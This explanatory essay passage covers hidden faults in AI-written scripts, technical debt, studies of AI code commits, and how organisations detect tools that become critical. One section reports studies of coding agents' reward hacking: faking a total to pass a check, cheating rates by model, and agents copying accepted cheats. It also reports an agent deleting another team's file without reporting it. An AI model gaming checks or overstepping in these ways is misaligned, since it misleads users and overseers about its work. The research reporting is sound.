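Premise 4 also applies to code, which leaves a fuller record than spreadsheets do. Version control software saves changes to a project, often with a note of who made them, so researchers can study AI-written changes in bulk. They usually call the faults they find technical debt, a metaphor that fits a maintained product better than a throwaway tool.

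### What Cunningham meant by debt

In 1992 Ward Cunningham's team was building a program for managing short-term investments. The team had started from a working prototype and rewritten the older parts many times. Cunningham compared releasing first-time code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up development if the team soon pays it back with a rewrite. Until then, the time spent working on code that isn't quite right is the interest, and enough unpaid debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

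Other engineers later stretched the term "technical debt" to cover almost any shortcut. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, a 2009 talk, Cunningham rejected the idea that debt means writing code badly now and tidying it later. In his version, a team borrows by releasing software that reflects a partial understanding of the problem, in order to learn from seeing it work. The team then refactors the code, reorganising it without changing what it does, so that it looks as if they had known what they were doing all along. This works only if the first version clearly expresses what its writers thought at the time.

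Suppose refactoring a program takes R hours and saves i hours on each later change. The time saved equals the time spent after R/i changes. A six-hour refactoring that saves two hours per change is worth doing if the team expects more than three changes.

### How well the comparison fits a throwaway tool

The maker of a throwaway tool expects no later changes, so refactoring it would waste time. If the maker runs the script once and deletes it, its technical debt never creates extra work. The debt metaphor therefore explains well why people are right to leave most quick scripts untidy.

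The debt metaphor works less well for the refund script. Nobody edited the script for a year, so it incurred no interest in Cunningham's sense, but its currency error became expensive once the retailer began selling to Canada. The wrong totals misled a finance team that didn't know about the shortcut, rather than slowing down the programmers who took it, as interest does. The loss was also zero for months and then large, instead of building up from the first day.

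A closer financial comparison might be a guarantee on someone else's loan, which costs nothing while the borrower keeps paying but may cost a great deal at once if the borrower stops. However, a company normally knows which guarantees it has given, while nobody at the retailer had recorded that the cash forecast relied on the script.

AI-written code also makes it harder to follow Cunningham's advice that code should express its writer's understanding. A vibe coder may understand the task, but that understanding is in the coder's head and the conversation with the assistant, and may not be in the code. If nobody keeps the conversation, a later reader can't tell a deliberate choice from a guess. The refund script might ignore currencies because the analyst said that every amount was in US dollars, or because the question never came up. An assistant could restructure the script in minutes,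 so this kind of debt takes less work to fix than it did in 1992, but the assistant would still have to guess why the script ignores currencies.

### What assistants add to public projects

Liu and colleagues looked for faults in 302,579 **commits**, or saved sets of changes, from 6,299 public projects on GitHub. Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin had written or helped to write each commit. The researchers counted a commit only if the project's history named the assistant, for example in the author's email address. They checked 100 random commits by hand and confirmed all but one, whose project was no longer online.

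They then ran **static analysis**, which examines code for suspicious patterns without running it, on each changed file as it was just before and just after the commit. They counted a warning as an issue introduced by the assistant if it appeared only in the later version and on a line that the commit had changed.

Across all five assistants, 9.1% of commits introduced at least one issue. The rate ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, though Liu and colleagues warn that people may use the assistants for different kinds of work. Most of the issues were **code smells**, signs of poor structure that makes code harder to understand or change but not necessarily wrong.

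| Type of issue | Number introduced | Share of all issues | Share of commits that introduced one | Compared with the number AI commits fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 8.5% | Slightly fewer |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 0.5% | More |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 1.7% | About 1.5 times as many |

About one commit in 180 introduced a correctness issue, a defect that can make the program fail. This rate doesn't measure how likely a throwaway tool is to be faulty, because a commit may change only two lines of an old program, whereas a new tool consists entirely of new code. The issues were also clustered, with commits that introduced any issue introducing 17.5 on average.

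Most of the correctness issues also fit premise 4 poorly. In 23,856 of the 28,931 cases, the code used an undefined name. A program normally crashes when it reaches such a line, so using the program tends to reveal the fault, though this may take a while if people rarely run that part. Devin made this mistake in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

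The most common issue, with 41,374 cases, was "broad exception handling", a code smell in which code catches every possible error instead of the few its writer had in mind. It can make a program produce wrong results, though static analysis would classify it as poor style. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a step that loaded a data file and silently carried on if anything went wrong. A developer fixed it within hours. If the refund script had the same flaw and the shops' file were missing one Monday, the script would print the total for only the website and telephone sales, with no warning that it was incomplete.

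Some of the security issues resemble latent errors because the danger depends on what happens to the code later. Copilot added a setting to a project called hysteria2 that passes commands to the operating system as plain text. This was harmless while the program wrote the whole command itself, but if text from a stranger became part of the command, an attacker might be able to run commands on the computer. A developer later removed the setting. Other issues posed a more immediate danger. In Microsoft's data-formulator, Copilot wrote code that put a name supplied by the user directly into a database query, which could have let an attacker read private data. That code stayed in the project for several weeks.

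AI commits also fixed 439,817 code smells in existing code, 7,069 more than they introduced. This benefit doesn't extend to new throwaway tools, which have no old code to clean up and contain only the faults the assistant introduces.

#### How long the issues stay

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and issues more than nine months old (22.8%). If developers were steadily working through the faults, the second figure should be lower. This is consistent with developers fixing most issues early and then no longer noticing the rest, although the two groups come from different commits and may differ in other ways.

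The 22.7% figure is rough. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 15% of the labels for whether an issue had survived were wrong. An issue also counted as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, even if they hadn't noticed the fault.

The maintainers of these projects probably fix AI-written code faster than most people do. Each project had at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), so other people were interested in it. Some maintainers also use static analysis, often called linting, as the researchers did. In Stirling-PDF, one removed an unused variable the day after Claude introduced it and described the change as fixing a linting error. An office worker with a script on a laptop is unlikely to run static analysis or know that it exists.

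### What static analysis misses

Static analysis compares code with a list of known bad patterns. Some of its warnings are false alarms; of 99 issues that Liu and colleagues checked by hand, about 85 were real. Static analysis also misses whole categories of problems, including poor overall design, missing documentation and inadequate tests.

The biggest gap in checking a throwaway tool against a list of bad code patterns is code that runs well but calculates the wrong thing. Suppose a manager wants to know how much a retailer paid out in refunds last month. The files list refunds by the date customers requested them, and the script adds up everything dated last month. Every line works as intended, but the manager meant the date of payment. Nothing in the code shows this, so no list of bad patterns could expose the mistake.

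The table lists four hypothetical faults in the refund script. Static analysis is best at detecting the faults that a user would notice anyway or that do no harm.

| Fault | Effect | Would static analysis flag it? | Would users notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misspelt variable name | The script crashes | Usually | Yes, at once |
| A variable that nothing uses | None | Yes | No, but it does no harm |
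| The script skips any file it can't open | The total is too low when a file is missing | Usually, as a code smell | Only if the drop is large |
| The script adds Canadian dollars to US dollars | The total is too high | No | Probably not |

Mistakes about meaning may account for a large share of the defects in code written by current assistants, as they did in the financial spreadsheets that Poeltl and colleagues tested. If scripts go wrong in similar ways, a clean static analysis report is weak evidence that a script is correct.

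### Whether AI-written code is worse than human code

Liu and colleagues didn't compare AI commits with human ones. Developers can use an assistant without leaving any trace in a project's history, so commits that appear to be human would include an unknown amount of AI-written code. The results show that assistants introduce faults, but they don't show whether people would have introduced fewer.

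*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. Most of the adopters started using Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how much more the adopters changed over time than the matched projects did. In a hypothetical case, if static-analysis warnings rose by 50% among adopters and by 15% in the matched projects over the same months, the estimated effect of Cursor would be an increase of about 30%, because 1.50 divided by 1.15 is about 1.30.

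He et al. also found a 30% increase in warnings. Code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by about 42%. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but after two months they were no faster than before, while the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

Much of the increase in warnings came from the amount of new code. When He and colleagues accounted for the size of each project, adopting Cursor no longer had a clear effect on warnings. The effect on complexity shrank to about 9%, so Cursor's code may still have been somewhat harder to follow than other code.

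That is only partly reassuring. If a department makes ten times as many scripts as before and the same share are faulty, it has ten times as many faulty scripts. Premise 4 requires only that hidden errors be common, and a large increase in output can make them common even if AI writes code no worse than people do.

The study also provides evidence for Cunningham's idea of interest on technical debt. By its estimates, doubling a project's complexity reduced the lines of code added later by about 65%, and doubling its warnings reduced them by about 50%. But complexity would have had to triple, or warnings rise fivefold, to cancel out Cursor's effect on speed. The researchers think it likely that many developers became frustrated and used Cursor less.

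Developers of the matched projects may well have used Copilot or ChatGPT, so the study measures what Cursor added to ordinary practice at the time. The tools are also old by now. Xia and Miller found extra bug fixes in agents' more recent code, which suggests more bugs but could also mean that people watched that code more closely. Neither study covers the models released in autumn 2026, which may make fewer mistakes.

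### Errors that look like success

Most of the faults described so far are honest mistakes, in which the assistant tried to do the task well but wrote bad code. An assistant can also aim to pass inspection instead of doing the task as intended. Researchers call this **reward hacking**, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

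Suppose the analyst mentions that last month's refunds came to $2,114,000 and asks for a script that reproduces this figure. The agent's first attempt comes out $40,000 short because it misreads some rows. The agent could correct how the script reads those rows, or it could add $40,000 to the total. Either script would pass the analyst's only check, which is whether the total matches. But the script that adds $40,000 would be wrong every month afterwards, and nobody who had seen it work would suspect the error.

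The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for models across the whole range.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
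| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's count includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The job looked done to the user because the space was free.

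These percentages don't measure the share of scripts that are faulty. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to detect cheating, and a request to add up three files gives a model fewer opportunities to cheat. The figures are also uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. They do show that the risk depends heavily on which model someone uses, and an office worker who wants a quick script may not know that the choice matters.

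Newer models seem to cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, though scripts that older models wrote may still be in use. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the concern that a model that cheats on small jobs may also cheat on important ones. With throwaway tools the connection can be more direct, because a script that an agent wrote for a small job may later be used for an important one.

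The way people accept quick scripts may encourage AI agents to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen other agents' work. People who can't read code apply much the same rule when they accept a script because it appears to work.

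Agents also copied one another. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid studied agents working in teams, so these rates may not hold in an office. But agents often read existing files before writing new ones, so a faked result in a shared folder could serve as a model for the next script.

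Even specialists have trouble catching this behaviour. Efroni notes that researchers usually rely on people or AI models to judge whether an agent cheated, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead planted shortcuts in the tasks so that a program could tell when an agent had taken one. The user of an ordinary script can't check for cheating this way because no shortcuts were planted.

### The November 2026 outages

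In November 2026 several large American systems failed within a week. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide, Microsoft's email service failed for millions of people, some customers of the bank Chase couldn't access their money, and the classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes rushed updates meant to protect old systems from attackers using AI, though its headline could suggest that AI-written code caused the failures.

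*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a newspaper report based on three people familiar with private talks in Congress. They said bank executives and the NSA had blamed hurried repairs for temporarily overwhelming their systems. AI models had been finding security flaws much faster than before, and organisations wanted to fix them before attackers with similar models got in. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked botched patches to the NSA and banking failures.

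Other failures had different causes. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that a contractor had been installing a new router at one of two sites that the FAA linked to its trouble, and that a software bug at JPMorgan Chase caused delays at other banks. AI contributed to these events most clearly by finding flaws faster than staff could test the repairs, which is a different problem from unreviewed AI-written code failing in use.

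Nobody can rule out that AI-written code contributed, since an assistant may have drafted some of the patches or the code with the bug. The public may never find out, because the federal board that used to investigate serious cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, and the affected organisations have largely investigated themselves.

The refund script does share one problem described by Amit Shah, who runs an AI company. He told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation, "not the systems it touches". If a program has dependants that nobody has listed, even a correct repair can break them. For instance, someone who fixed the refund script by adding a currency column might move the total to a different cell, and the cash forecast would then read the wrong one.

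### Documented failures of AI-made tools

A real counterpart to the refund script would need a record that an AI assistant made the tool, signs that its maker meant it for a minor or temporary purpose, proof that others came to rely on it without a recorded decision, and a serious loss that investigators traced to it. None of the failures described above has all four. The November outages hit systems that were critical from the start. Firecrawl and data-formulator are public products with maintainers. The racecourse spreadsheet behind the shortened Hobart Cup stayed in use after the people who knew its flaw were gone, but there is no sign that an AI made it.

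Large collections of complaints about AI agents exist, but they don't track defects in throwaway tools that became critical. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions, 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. It rated about 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. The reports are unverified, and most describe an agent overstepping its instructions or doing damage during a task, often with the user there to see the result.

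Such a collection also misses nearly all of the errors described in premise 4, because people report only what they notice, and a script can be wrong for a year without anyone noticing. When someone does find the error, they may not know that an assistant wrote the script, since office scripts rarely carry the kind of authorship record that Liu and colleagues relied on. A company that has lost money this way also has little reason to publicize it. Public incidents are therefore a poor way to estimate how often throwaway tools cause serious harm. A company that wants to know its own exposure would learn more by looking for the scripts that its forecasts already depend on.

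## Noticing that a tool has become critical

Premise 5 is that organisations often fail to notice that the stakes have risen. One way to test this is to look at an organisation that deliberately searched for its critical tools, since anything it missed would probably have gone unnoticed in an ordinary year. *Controlling End User Computing Applications* (Chambers and Hamill, 2008) describes such a search at a bank, where Chambers and Hamill worked on a project to control spreadsheets and other tools that staff had built.

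### An auditor's remark at a bank

The bank was mid-sized, international and growing fast. Its main computer systems were robust but lagged behind its new financial products, so staff filled the gaps with spreadsheets, small databases and reporting programs. Then the external auditors remarked that the bank depended heavily on complex spreadsheets, particularly to produce its financial accounts. The bank replaced the spreadsheet that worried them most, but the same problem affected several departments.

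It responded with a policy that made managers responsible for the risks of the tools their departments used. To keep managers from spending time on trivial files, the policy treated a tool as critical to the business if it met any of six criteria:

- Staff used it for financial or regulatory reporting.
- It could change the bank's financial statements by a material amount, meaning enough to matter to their readers.
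- Staff used it to decide on significant investments or spending.
- Staff used it to run a core part of the business.
- It supported decisions about actual or potential revenue.
- Staff sent it outside the bank.

All six concern what people do with a tool or what it could affect, not how it works. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had suggested rating spreadsheets by complexity (low, medium or high) and use (operational, analytical or financial), with highly complex financial spreadsheets ranked as the riskiest. Chambers and Hamill found this less useful because transactions of more than €1 billion were common at the bank, so even a simple spreadsheet could cause a large loss.

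Complexity mainly affects how likely a tool is to contain a mistake, while the size of the loss depends on what people do with the result. Suppose a complicated model has a 90% chance of containing an error that would cost €1,000, and a spreadsheet that multiplies one payment by one exchange rate has a 1% chance of containing an error that would cost €1 million. The expected loss is €900 for the model and €10,000 for the spreadsheet. Complexity is still worth recording because it helps reviewers estimate how much work a check would take.

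The refund script would always have scored low on complexity. But under the bank's criteria, it would have become critical once the cash forecast relied on it, because the forecast guided spending on new staff.

But the bank's criteria were broad. Almost any file in a sales department supports decisions about revenue, and people routinely email spreadsheets to outsiders. Chambers and Hamill report that some managers declared too many tools and others too few, and that managers often needed help applying the guidelines.

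*The Importance and Criticality of Spreadsheets in the City of London* (Croll, 2005) describes a scale that a financial regulator planned to use to rank spreadsheets by who would suffer from an error. An error in a "critical" spreadsheet could compromise a government, a regulator or a market. An error in a "key" one could badly misstate a firm's assets, costs or profits, and an error in an "important" one could harm somebody's career. An error in a "personal" spreadsheet, the lowest rank, would do little damage.

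The regulator wanted firms to mark each spreadsheet with its category. Such a label can go out of date without anyone changing the file. The refund script would have been "personal" on its first day and probably "key" a year later. The regulator also planned for at least two people at the firm and two on its own staff to know what each critical spreadsheet was for, which is a more durable safeguard than a label.

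### What managers left off the list

To compile an inventory, the bank sent every manager a template and asked them to list their critical tools. For each tool, they had to give its name and owner, how many people used it, how often it changed and what checks it received.

The project team had to work hard to get managers to reply, and it was never sure its list of applications was complete. Some tools had become so much a part of daily work that people no longer thought of them as applications. The team also found several highly critical applications that nobody had listed because people thought they were somebody else's responsibility.

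Something similar could easily have happened to the refund script. The analyst's former manager might have assumed it belonged to the colleague who scheduled it, while that colleague assumed it belonged to the analyst. The finance team would have listed its cash forecast but not the script, which it had never seen. The script could therefore have been left off the list even if everyone had answered honestly.

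People can also know their tools matter and keep no list of them. Mkamanga and Thorne surveyed 71 employees of a water utility in Malawi for *Exploring Spreadsheet Use and Practices in a Technologically Constrained Setting* (2021). More than 70% considered spreadsheets critical to their jobs, but 73% didn't catalogue theirs. The utility had few other reliable systems, so its staff may have depended on spreadsheets more than most office workers do. A spreadsheet can also be critical to one person's job without being critical to the organisation.

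Senior people may be reluctant to look for critical tools. Croll interviewed about twenty practitioners in London's financial industry and reports "endemic denial" at the highest level about how widely firms used spreadsheets. Few managers at the bank felt responsible for the problem, since they believed their own tools were well controlled or unimportant. People who hide their use of an AI assistant may also not mention the tools it made. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a global survey of 48,000 people in which 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI.

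This evidence supports premise 5, but it doesn't show how often organisations overlook a critical tool. Chambers and Hamill don't give the number of unlisted applications, and a list made at a single point in time can't show when each tool became critical. The made-up company in the first section overlooked half its dangerous tools, and nothing here confirms or refutes that figure.

Asking people still has one large advantage over the automated methods below, which is that people can explain what a tool is for.

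### Why the bank struggled to add controls

Once managers had listed a critical tool, they had to control it or move its work into the bank's main systems. The controls covered versions, changes, access, recovery after a failure, documentation and testing. Managers could rarely move the work soon, because the IT department had a long queue of requests. In some cases staff were putting a lot of effort into reports that the main systems could already produce.

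Most managers therefore had to add controls, and many didn't have the skills to do so. The requirements would have been familiar to a software developer, but Chambers and Hamill underestimated how much help everyone else would need. More than 70 people came to their training sessions on good practice in Excel. All used it regularly, but only five had ever taken a course in it.

The way some tools worked also made controls almost meaningless. One spreadsheet compared the trades in the bank's trading system with those in its main accounting record. A 400-line macro, recorded from somebody's actions in Excel, loaded and arranged the two sets of data. Staff then heavily edited the result by hand to make up for flaws in the original reports. Testing this process would have required producing the whole report again independently, so the team concluded that the spreadsheet needed rebuilding with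 a check at each stage of the editing. An AI assistant could probably rebuild the macro quickly today, but somebody would still have to explain why staff made each manual correction.

The project lost executive support after changes in the bank's leadership, and the bank suspended it. A longer-standing problem was ownership. Everyone agreed that managers were responsible for their own tools, but not on who should maintain the common list, organise training and buy software for the whole bank. The obvious candidates were the IT and operational risk departments, but neither would take the job or its budget. Chambers and Hamill concluded that getting an organisation to agree on who does this work is harder than finding the tools or reducing their risks.

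The project dealt with the auditors' complaint and gave the bank its first inventory of critical tools. The policy also required managers to consult the head of IT about new ones. That would help with tools that are critical from the start, but nobody would have thought the refund script worth mentioning on its first day.

### Searching for tools automatically

Software can find files that people forget to report. *Spreadsheets in Financial Departments* (McDaid, MacRuairi and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that examined more than 65,000 spreadsheets on the shared drives of two finance departments, one in a government-sector organisation and the other at a food wholesaler. The program recorded each file's size, formulas, dates and links to other files.

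About 26% of the government-sector organisation's spreadsheets and 17% of the wholesaler's drew data from other files. One of the wholesaler's files, a daily bank report, fed more than 250 others, one of which fed 45 files. Staff often repeated a task by copying the previous period's file, so some of the 250 may have been old copies that no longer mattered. Many links pointed to files that had moved or to temporary copies of email attachments. Managers who saw diagrams of the links were concerned that some links led to old versions, and seemed unaware of what happens when somebody renames a linked file.

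A scan of this kind is useful because a link between two spreadsheets is hard to find from the one being read. The formula that creates the link is in the other file, so someone who opened the shared spreadsheet of refund totals would find no sign in its cells that the cash forecast used it. A program can find the link by searching every file on the drive for formulas that refer to the refund spreadsheet.

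The scan skipped the staff's own computers and couldn't open 3,263 password-protected files at the wholesaler, and some of the most important files may have been among them. It also didn't show whether a link still mattered to the business. A similar scan at the refund retailer would have found the link from the forecast but missed the script, which isn't a spreadsheet and ran from an office computer.

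Canale and Soulis examined what current discovery methods can show about unapproved AI agents on Windows computers. A software inventory lists installed products, so it misses a script of a few dozen lines that has no installer. Network monitoring may reveal a connection to an AI company without showing which program made it. On their test laptop, a commercial coding agent left six kinds of evidence, including installation records and settings. A short home-made agent left only two, its connection to an AI service and the commands it ran.

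Their own detector combines several kinds of evidence. In five rounds of tests with ordinary user rights, it found each of 12 simulated agents at least three times and raised no false alarms on nine ordinary programs. The researchers had corrected the detector after earlier rounds of the same tests, so it may perform worse elsewhere. When an agent worked in short bursts, a single scan caught it only about a third of the time.

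The refund script contacts no AI service when it runs, so even a perfect AI detector would have missed it. The retailer could have found it only by searching its computers for scheduled tasks, and a task's name and start time wouldn't have shown that a cash forecast relied on it.

Finding unapproved tools can still limit how many pile up. In a simple version of Canale and Soulis's model, staff create a fixed number of tools each month and a fixed share of the existing ones disappear. The total settles at the number created divided by that share. If staff create 50 tools a month, the total settles at 1,000 when 5% disappear each month and at 500 when 10% do. Some tools disappear because people abandon them, but a company can deliberately retire a tool only after finding it. Canale and Soulis also warn that the total could grow exponentially if AI agents build more agents faster than companies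 retire them, though they know of no measurement of how fast this happens.

### Signals from changing use

A company could also watch for changes in how people use the tools it knows about. It then wouldn't have to predict on the first day which tools will become important, something even expert developers do poorly. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google system that helps programs on many computers coordinate, for example by agreeing on which of them is in charge. Google reviewed how teams planned to use Chubby, but developers often couldn't predict how their own services would grow. Google also didn't predict that Chubby's most popular use would be helping programs find one another.

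#### Number of users

One Google team wrote a small module to track data uploads and stored some of its records in Chubby. Only a few people made these uploads, and only rarely. Two other services then adopted the module for a much larger group of users. Eventually, every user action rewrote an entire 1.5-megabyte file, and the records took up more space than all other Chubby clients' data combined. Moving them elsewhere took about a year, partly because the services' maintainers were busy. A rise in the number of users would have been an early warning.

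Counting users doesn't always show how critical a tool is. A payroll script may have only one user, even though a thousand people depend on it for their wages. The count can also miss programs that use the tool and people who see only a copy of its output.

#### Schedules

Someone who schedules a tool to run automatically expects to need it again, and the schedule is easy to detect on a computer the company manages. But many scheduled tasks are trivial, and a person who runs an important script by hand every quarter never creates a schedule.

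#### Links to other systems

Links between files or programs are a more direct sign of dependence. An article from USENIX, an association for computing professionals, describes how engineers divided the services behind Google Maps into two groups and used monitoring data to find risky connections between the groups before they caused a major failure. This would be harder in an office, because a person who copies a number from one file to another by hand leaves no link.

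A tool can be linked to a service without being critical to it. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) calls a dependency critical if its malfunction causes a corresponding malfunction in the service that uses it. By that test, the source of a dashboard's main figure may be critical, but the source of a decorative chart isn't.

#### New data or permissions

A tool can do more harm once it starts handling customer records or gains permission to make payments, even if its users stay the same. Companies often record new permissions because somebody has to grant them. However, a script normally runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, so it can begin writing to a shared file without anyone requesting access. A new kind of data is even harder to detect when it arrives in the usual file and format.

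#### False alarms

Some tools that aren't critical also show each signal. In the made-up company from the first section, 100 of the 1,000 surviving tools were critical. Suppose that 90% of the critical tools and 40% of the others have more than one user. Checking every tool with a second user would mean examining 450 tools to find 90 critical ones. If other systems read the output of 70% of the critical tools and 5% of the others, checking only the tools with these links would mean examining 115 to find 70 critical ones. This would be much less work but would miss 20 more critical tools.

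### Switching a tool off to see who complains

If nobody knows who uses a tool, a company can switch it off and see whether anyone complains. IT staff call this a scream test. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* describes how engineers used it nearly a decade ago, before moving the company's work to the cloud. They had no good inventory of their servers and didn't always know who owned them, so they turned off machines that seemed inactive. About 15% of all machines turned out to be unnecessary, more than the engineers had expected. Microsoft now asks every six months who still uses each machine.

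The length of the test matters. A system administrator quoted in Red Hat's *What is your Linux server hardware decommissioning process?* describes disconnecting a system for two weeks. If people need a tool on one day in every T days, and a test of w days starts at a random time, the chance that the test includes that day is

w/T,

as long as w is no greater than T. A two-week test therefore has about a 47% chance of catching a monthly task, a 15% chance of catching a quarterly one and a 4% chance of catching an annual one. Microsoft's engineers did find machines that people needed for only a few days a month or at busy times of the year.

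A gentler test reduces the harm to anyone who relies on the tool. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* describes a team that gradually limits what a server can do until its owner responds. But a test that is too gentle may get no response. Burrows reports that when Google added delays to one type of Chubby request to discourage wasteful programs, developers noticed only once the delays exceeded ten seconds and happened repeatedly.

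Google also interrupts Chubby on purpose, although it knows that people use it. According to *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in Google's book on reliability engineering, the worldwide version of Chubby failed so rarely that teams began building services that assumed it never would. When it did fail, those services failed too. Google's engineers now set an availability target for Chubby, and if real failures haven't brought it down to that target in a given quarter, they take it offline themselves. Teams that rely on it too heavily find out soon after they start, while the mistake is still fairly easy to fix.

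Google's engineers plan these interruptions and can end them, and the affected teams can redesign their services. But an office that switches off a forgotten script may have nobody who knows how to restart it. It would be reckless to try this with a tool that might control medical equipment or pay wages. Short interruptions are safer but reveal less. Of the 61 Chubby outages Burrows counted over a few weeks, 52 lasted less than 30 seconds, and most applications coped with outages that short.

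Switching a tool off also doesn't show whether its results are correct, and it may not even show who uses them. If someone had turned off the office computer that ran the refund script, the previous Monday's total would have stayed in the shared spreadsheet. The cash forecast would have kept using it, and perhaps nobody would have complained. Replacing the total with an error value would have been a better test. Spreadsheet formulas usually pass errors on, so the forecast would have stopped producing a figure the next time it updated.

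### When the refund script would have set off an alarm

The refund script gave several signs that its stakes were rising, though the company could have detected only some of them automatically.

| When | What happened | Signal | Where the company could have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | The analyst ran the script again | Repeated use | The analyst's computer |
| Third month | A colleague copied the script | New user | Probably nowhere |
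| Soon afterwards | The colleague scheduled the copy | Schedule | The office computer's list of tasks |
| Soon afterwards | The copy wrote to a shared spreadsheet | New place for its output, but no new permission | The spreadsheet's edit history |
| Before the ninth month | Finance linked its forecast to the total | Link to another system | The forecast's formulas |
| Ninth month | The analyst left | Loss of the maker | Staff records |
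| Twelfth month | Canadian refunds appeared in the website's file | New data | The retailer's plans to sell in Canada |

The new data was the signal most closely tied to the error, but an automatic check could easily have missed it because the weekly total still looked plausible. The people planning the Canadian launch could have asked which tools used the website's refund file, but they could have found the answer only in an inventory that recorded which files each tool used.

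The best opportunity to notice was when the cash forecast was linked to the script. By then the script was helping to guide spending, and it wouldn't produce a wrong total for at least three more months. After an alarm, somebody would still have had to review the script to find the currency problem, but the analyst still worked at the retailer and could have explained how the script worked.

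## When to review: at creation, on a change of use, or continuously

A company can review a tool when somebody makes it, when people start using it for something more important, or repeatedly for as long as it runs. The timing affects what a reviewer can know. On the refund script's first day, a reviewer could have asked the analyst what the script was for, but couldn't have known that a cash forecast would rely on it. The analyst had left by the time a reviewer could have seen that connection a year later.

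### Review at creation

The simplest policy is to have a second person check every tool before anyone relies on it. Nobody has to guess which tools will become important or watch how people use them, and the maker is available to answer questions. Google does something close to this for almost every change to its code. This policy is also safer for a tool that could do serious harm the first time it runs, such as a script that deletes old files from a shared folder.

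The drawback is that most of the effort goes into tools that soon disappear. Suppose a department makes 1,000 scripts a year, each with the 2% chance of becoming critical from the earlier calculation. Reviewing each for an hour takes 1,000 hours, about 980 of them spent on scripts that never become critical. Each of these 980 reviews costs $60 and prevents an average loss of $6.

The policy is also hard to enforce outside a software team. Zeltser, a security executive, argues in *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding* that approval before use doesn't work when people who aren't developers build apps outside the usual channels. A programmer at Google has to submit code to a shared system that can refuse it, whereas an office worker can run a script on a laptop without submitting it anywhere.

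Reviewers may also learn less from talking with the maker than they once did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, points out that reviewers may no longer be able to tell from the code how much effort or understanding went into it. The respondents didn't reject AI-written changes outright, but when the maker can't answer a reviewer's questions, the reviewer has to do more of the work alone.

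Even a good reviewer can test a tool only against the uses that somebody has in mind. A colleague would have been right to approve the refund script for a monthly meeting, but the finance team might later hear that it was reviewed and assume that the approval covers a cash forecast too. An approval is much less likely to mislead people if it records the use that the reviewer considered and assumptions such as "all amounts are in US dollars".

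### Review on a change of use

Under the second policy, people can make and use small tools freely, and the company reviews a tool when it takes on a more important job. This focuses the company's effort on the few tools that could cause a large loss. The reviewer can also see who uses the output and test the tool on real data, instead of guessing how it might be used.

Somebody has to notice the change, which the previous section showed is easy to miss. Zeltser suggests flagging a tool for review when its builder leaves or changes roles, events that companies already record. The retailer could have caught the refund script this way in the ninth month, three months before the first Canadian refunds. But this only works if the company knows which tools the person built, and people who keep such records by hand tend to stop. Croll (2009), in *Spreadsheets and the Financial Collapse*, reports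 that manual systems for controlling spreadsheets fall into disrepair within about a year.

Late reviews are expensive too. Croll describes a very large institution that hired over 30 specialist contractors "for a substantial period" to correct and validate more than 750 critical spreadsheets. It was one of the few British organisations Croll knew to be tackling the problem thoroughly. Others were placing untested spreadsheets under formal control, which prevents unauthorised changes but preserves any errors.

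A reviewer may also feel pressure to approve a tool that people already depend on. Rejecting the script on Friday would be unpopular if the finance team needs the refund total on Monday.

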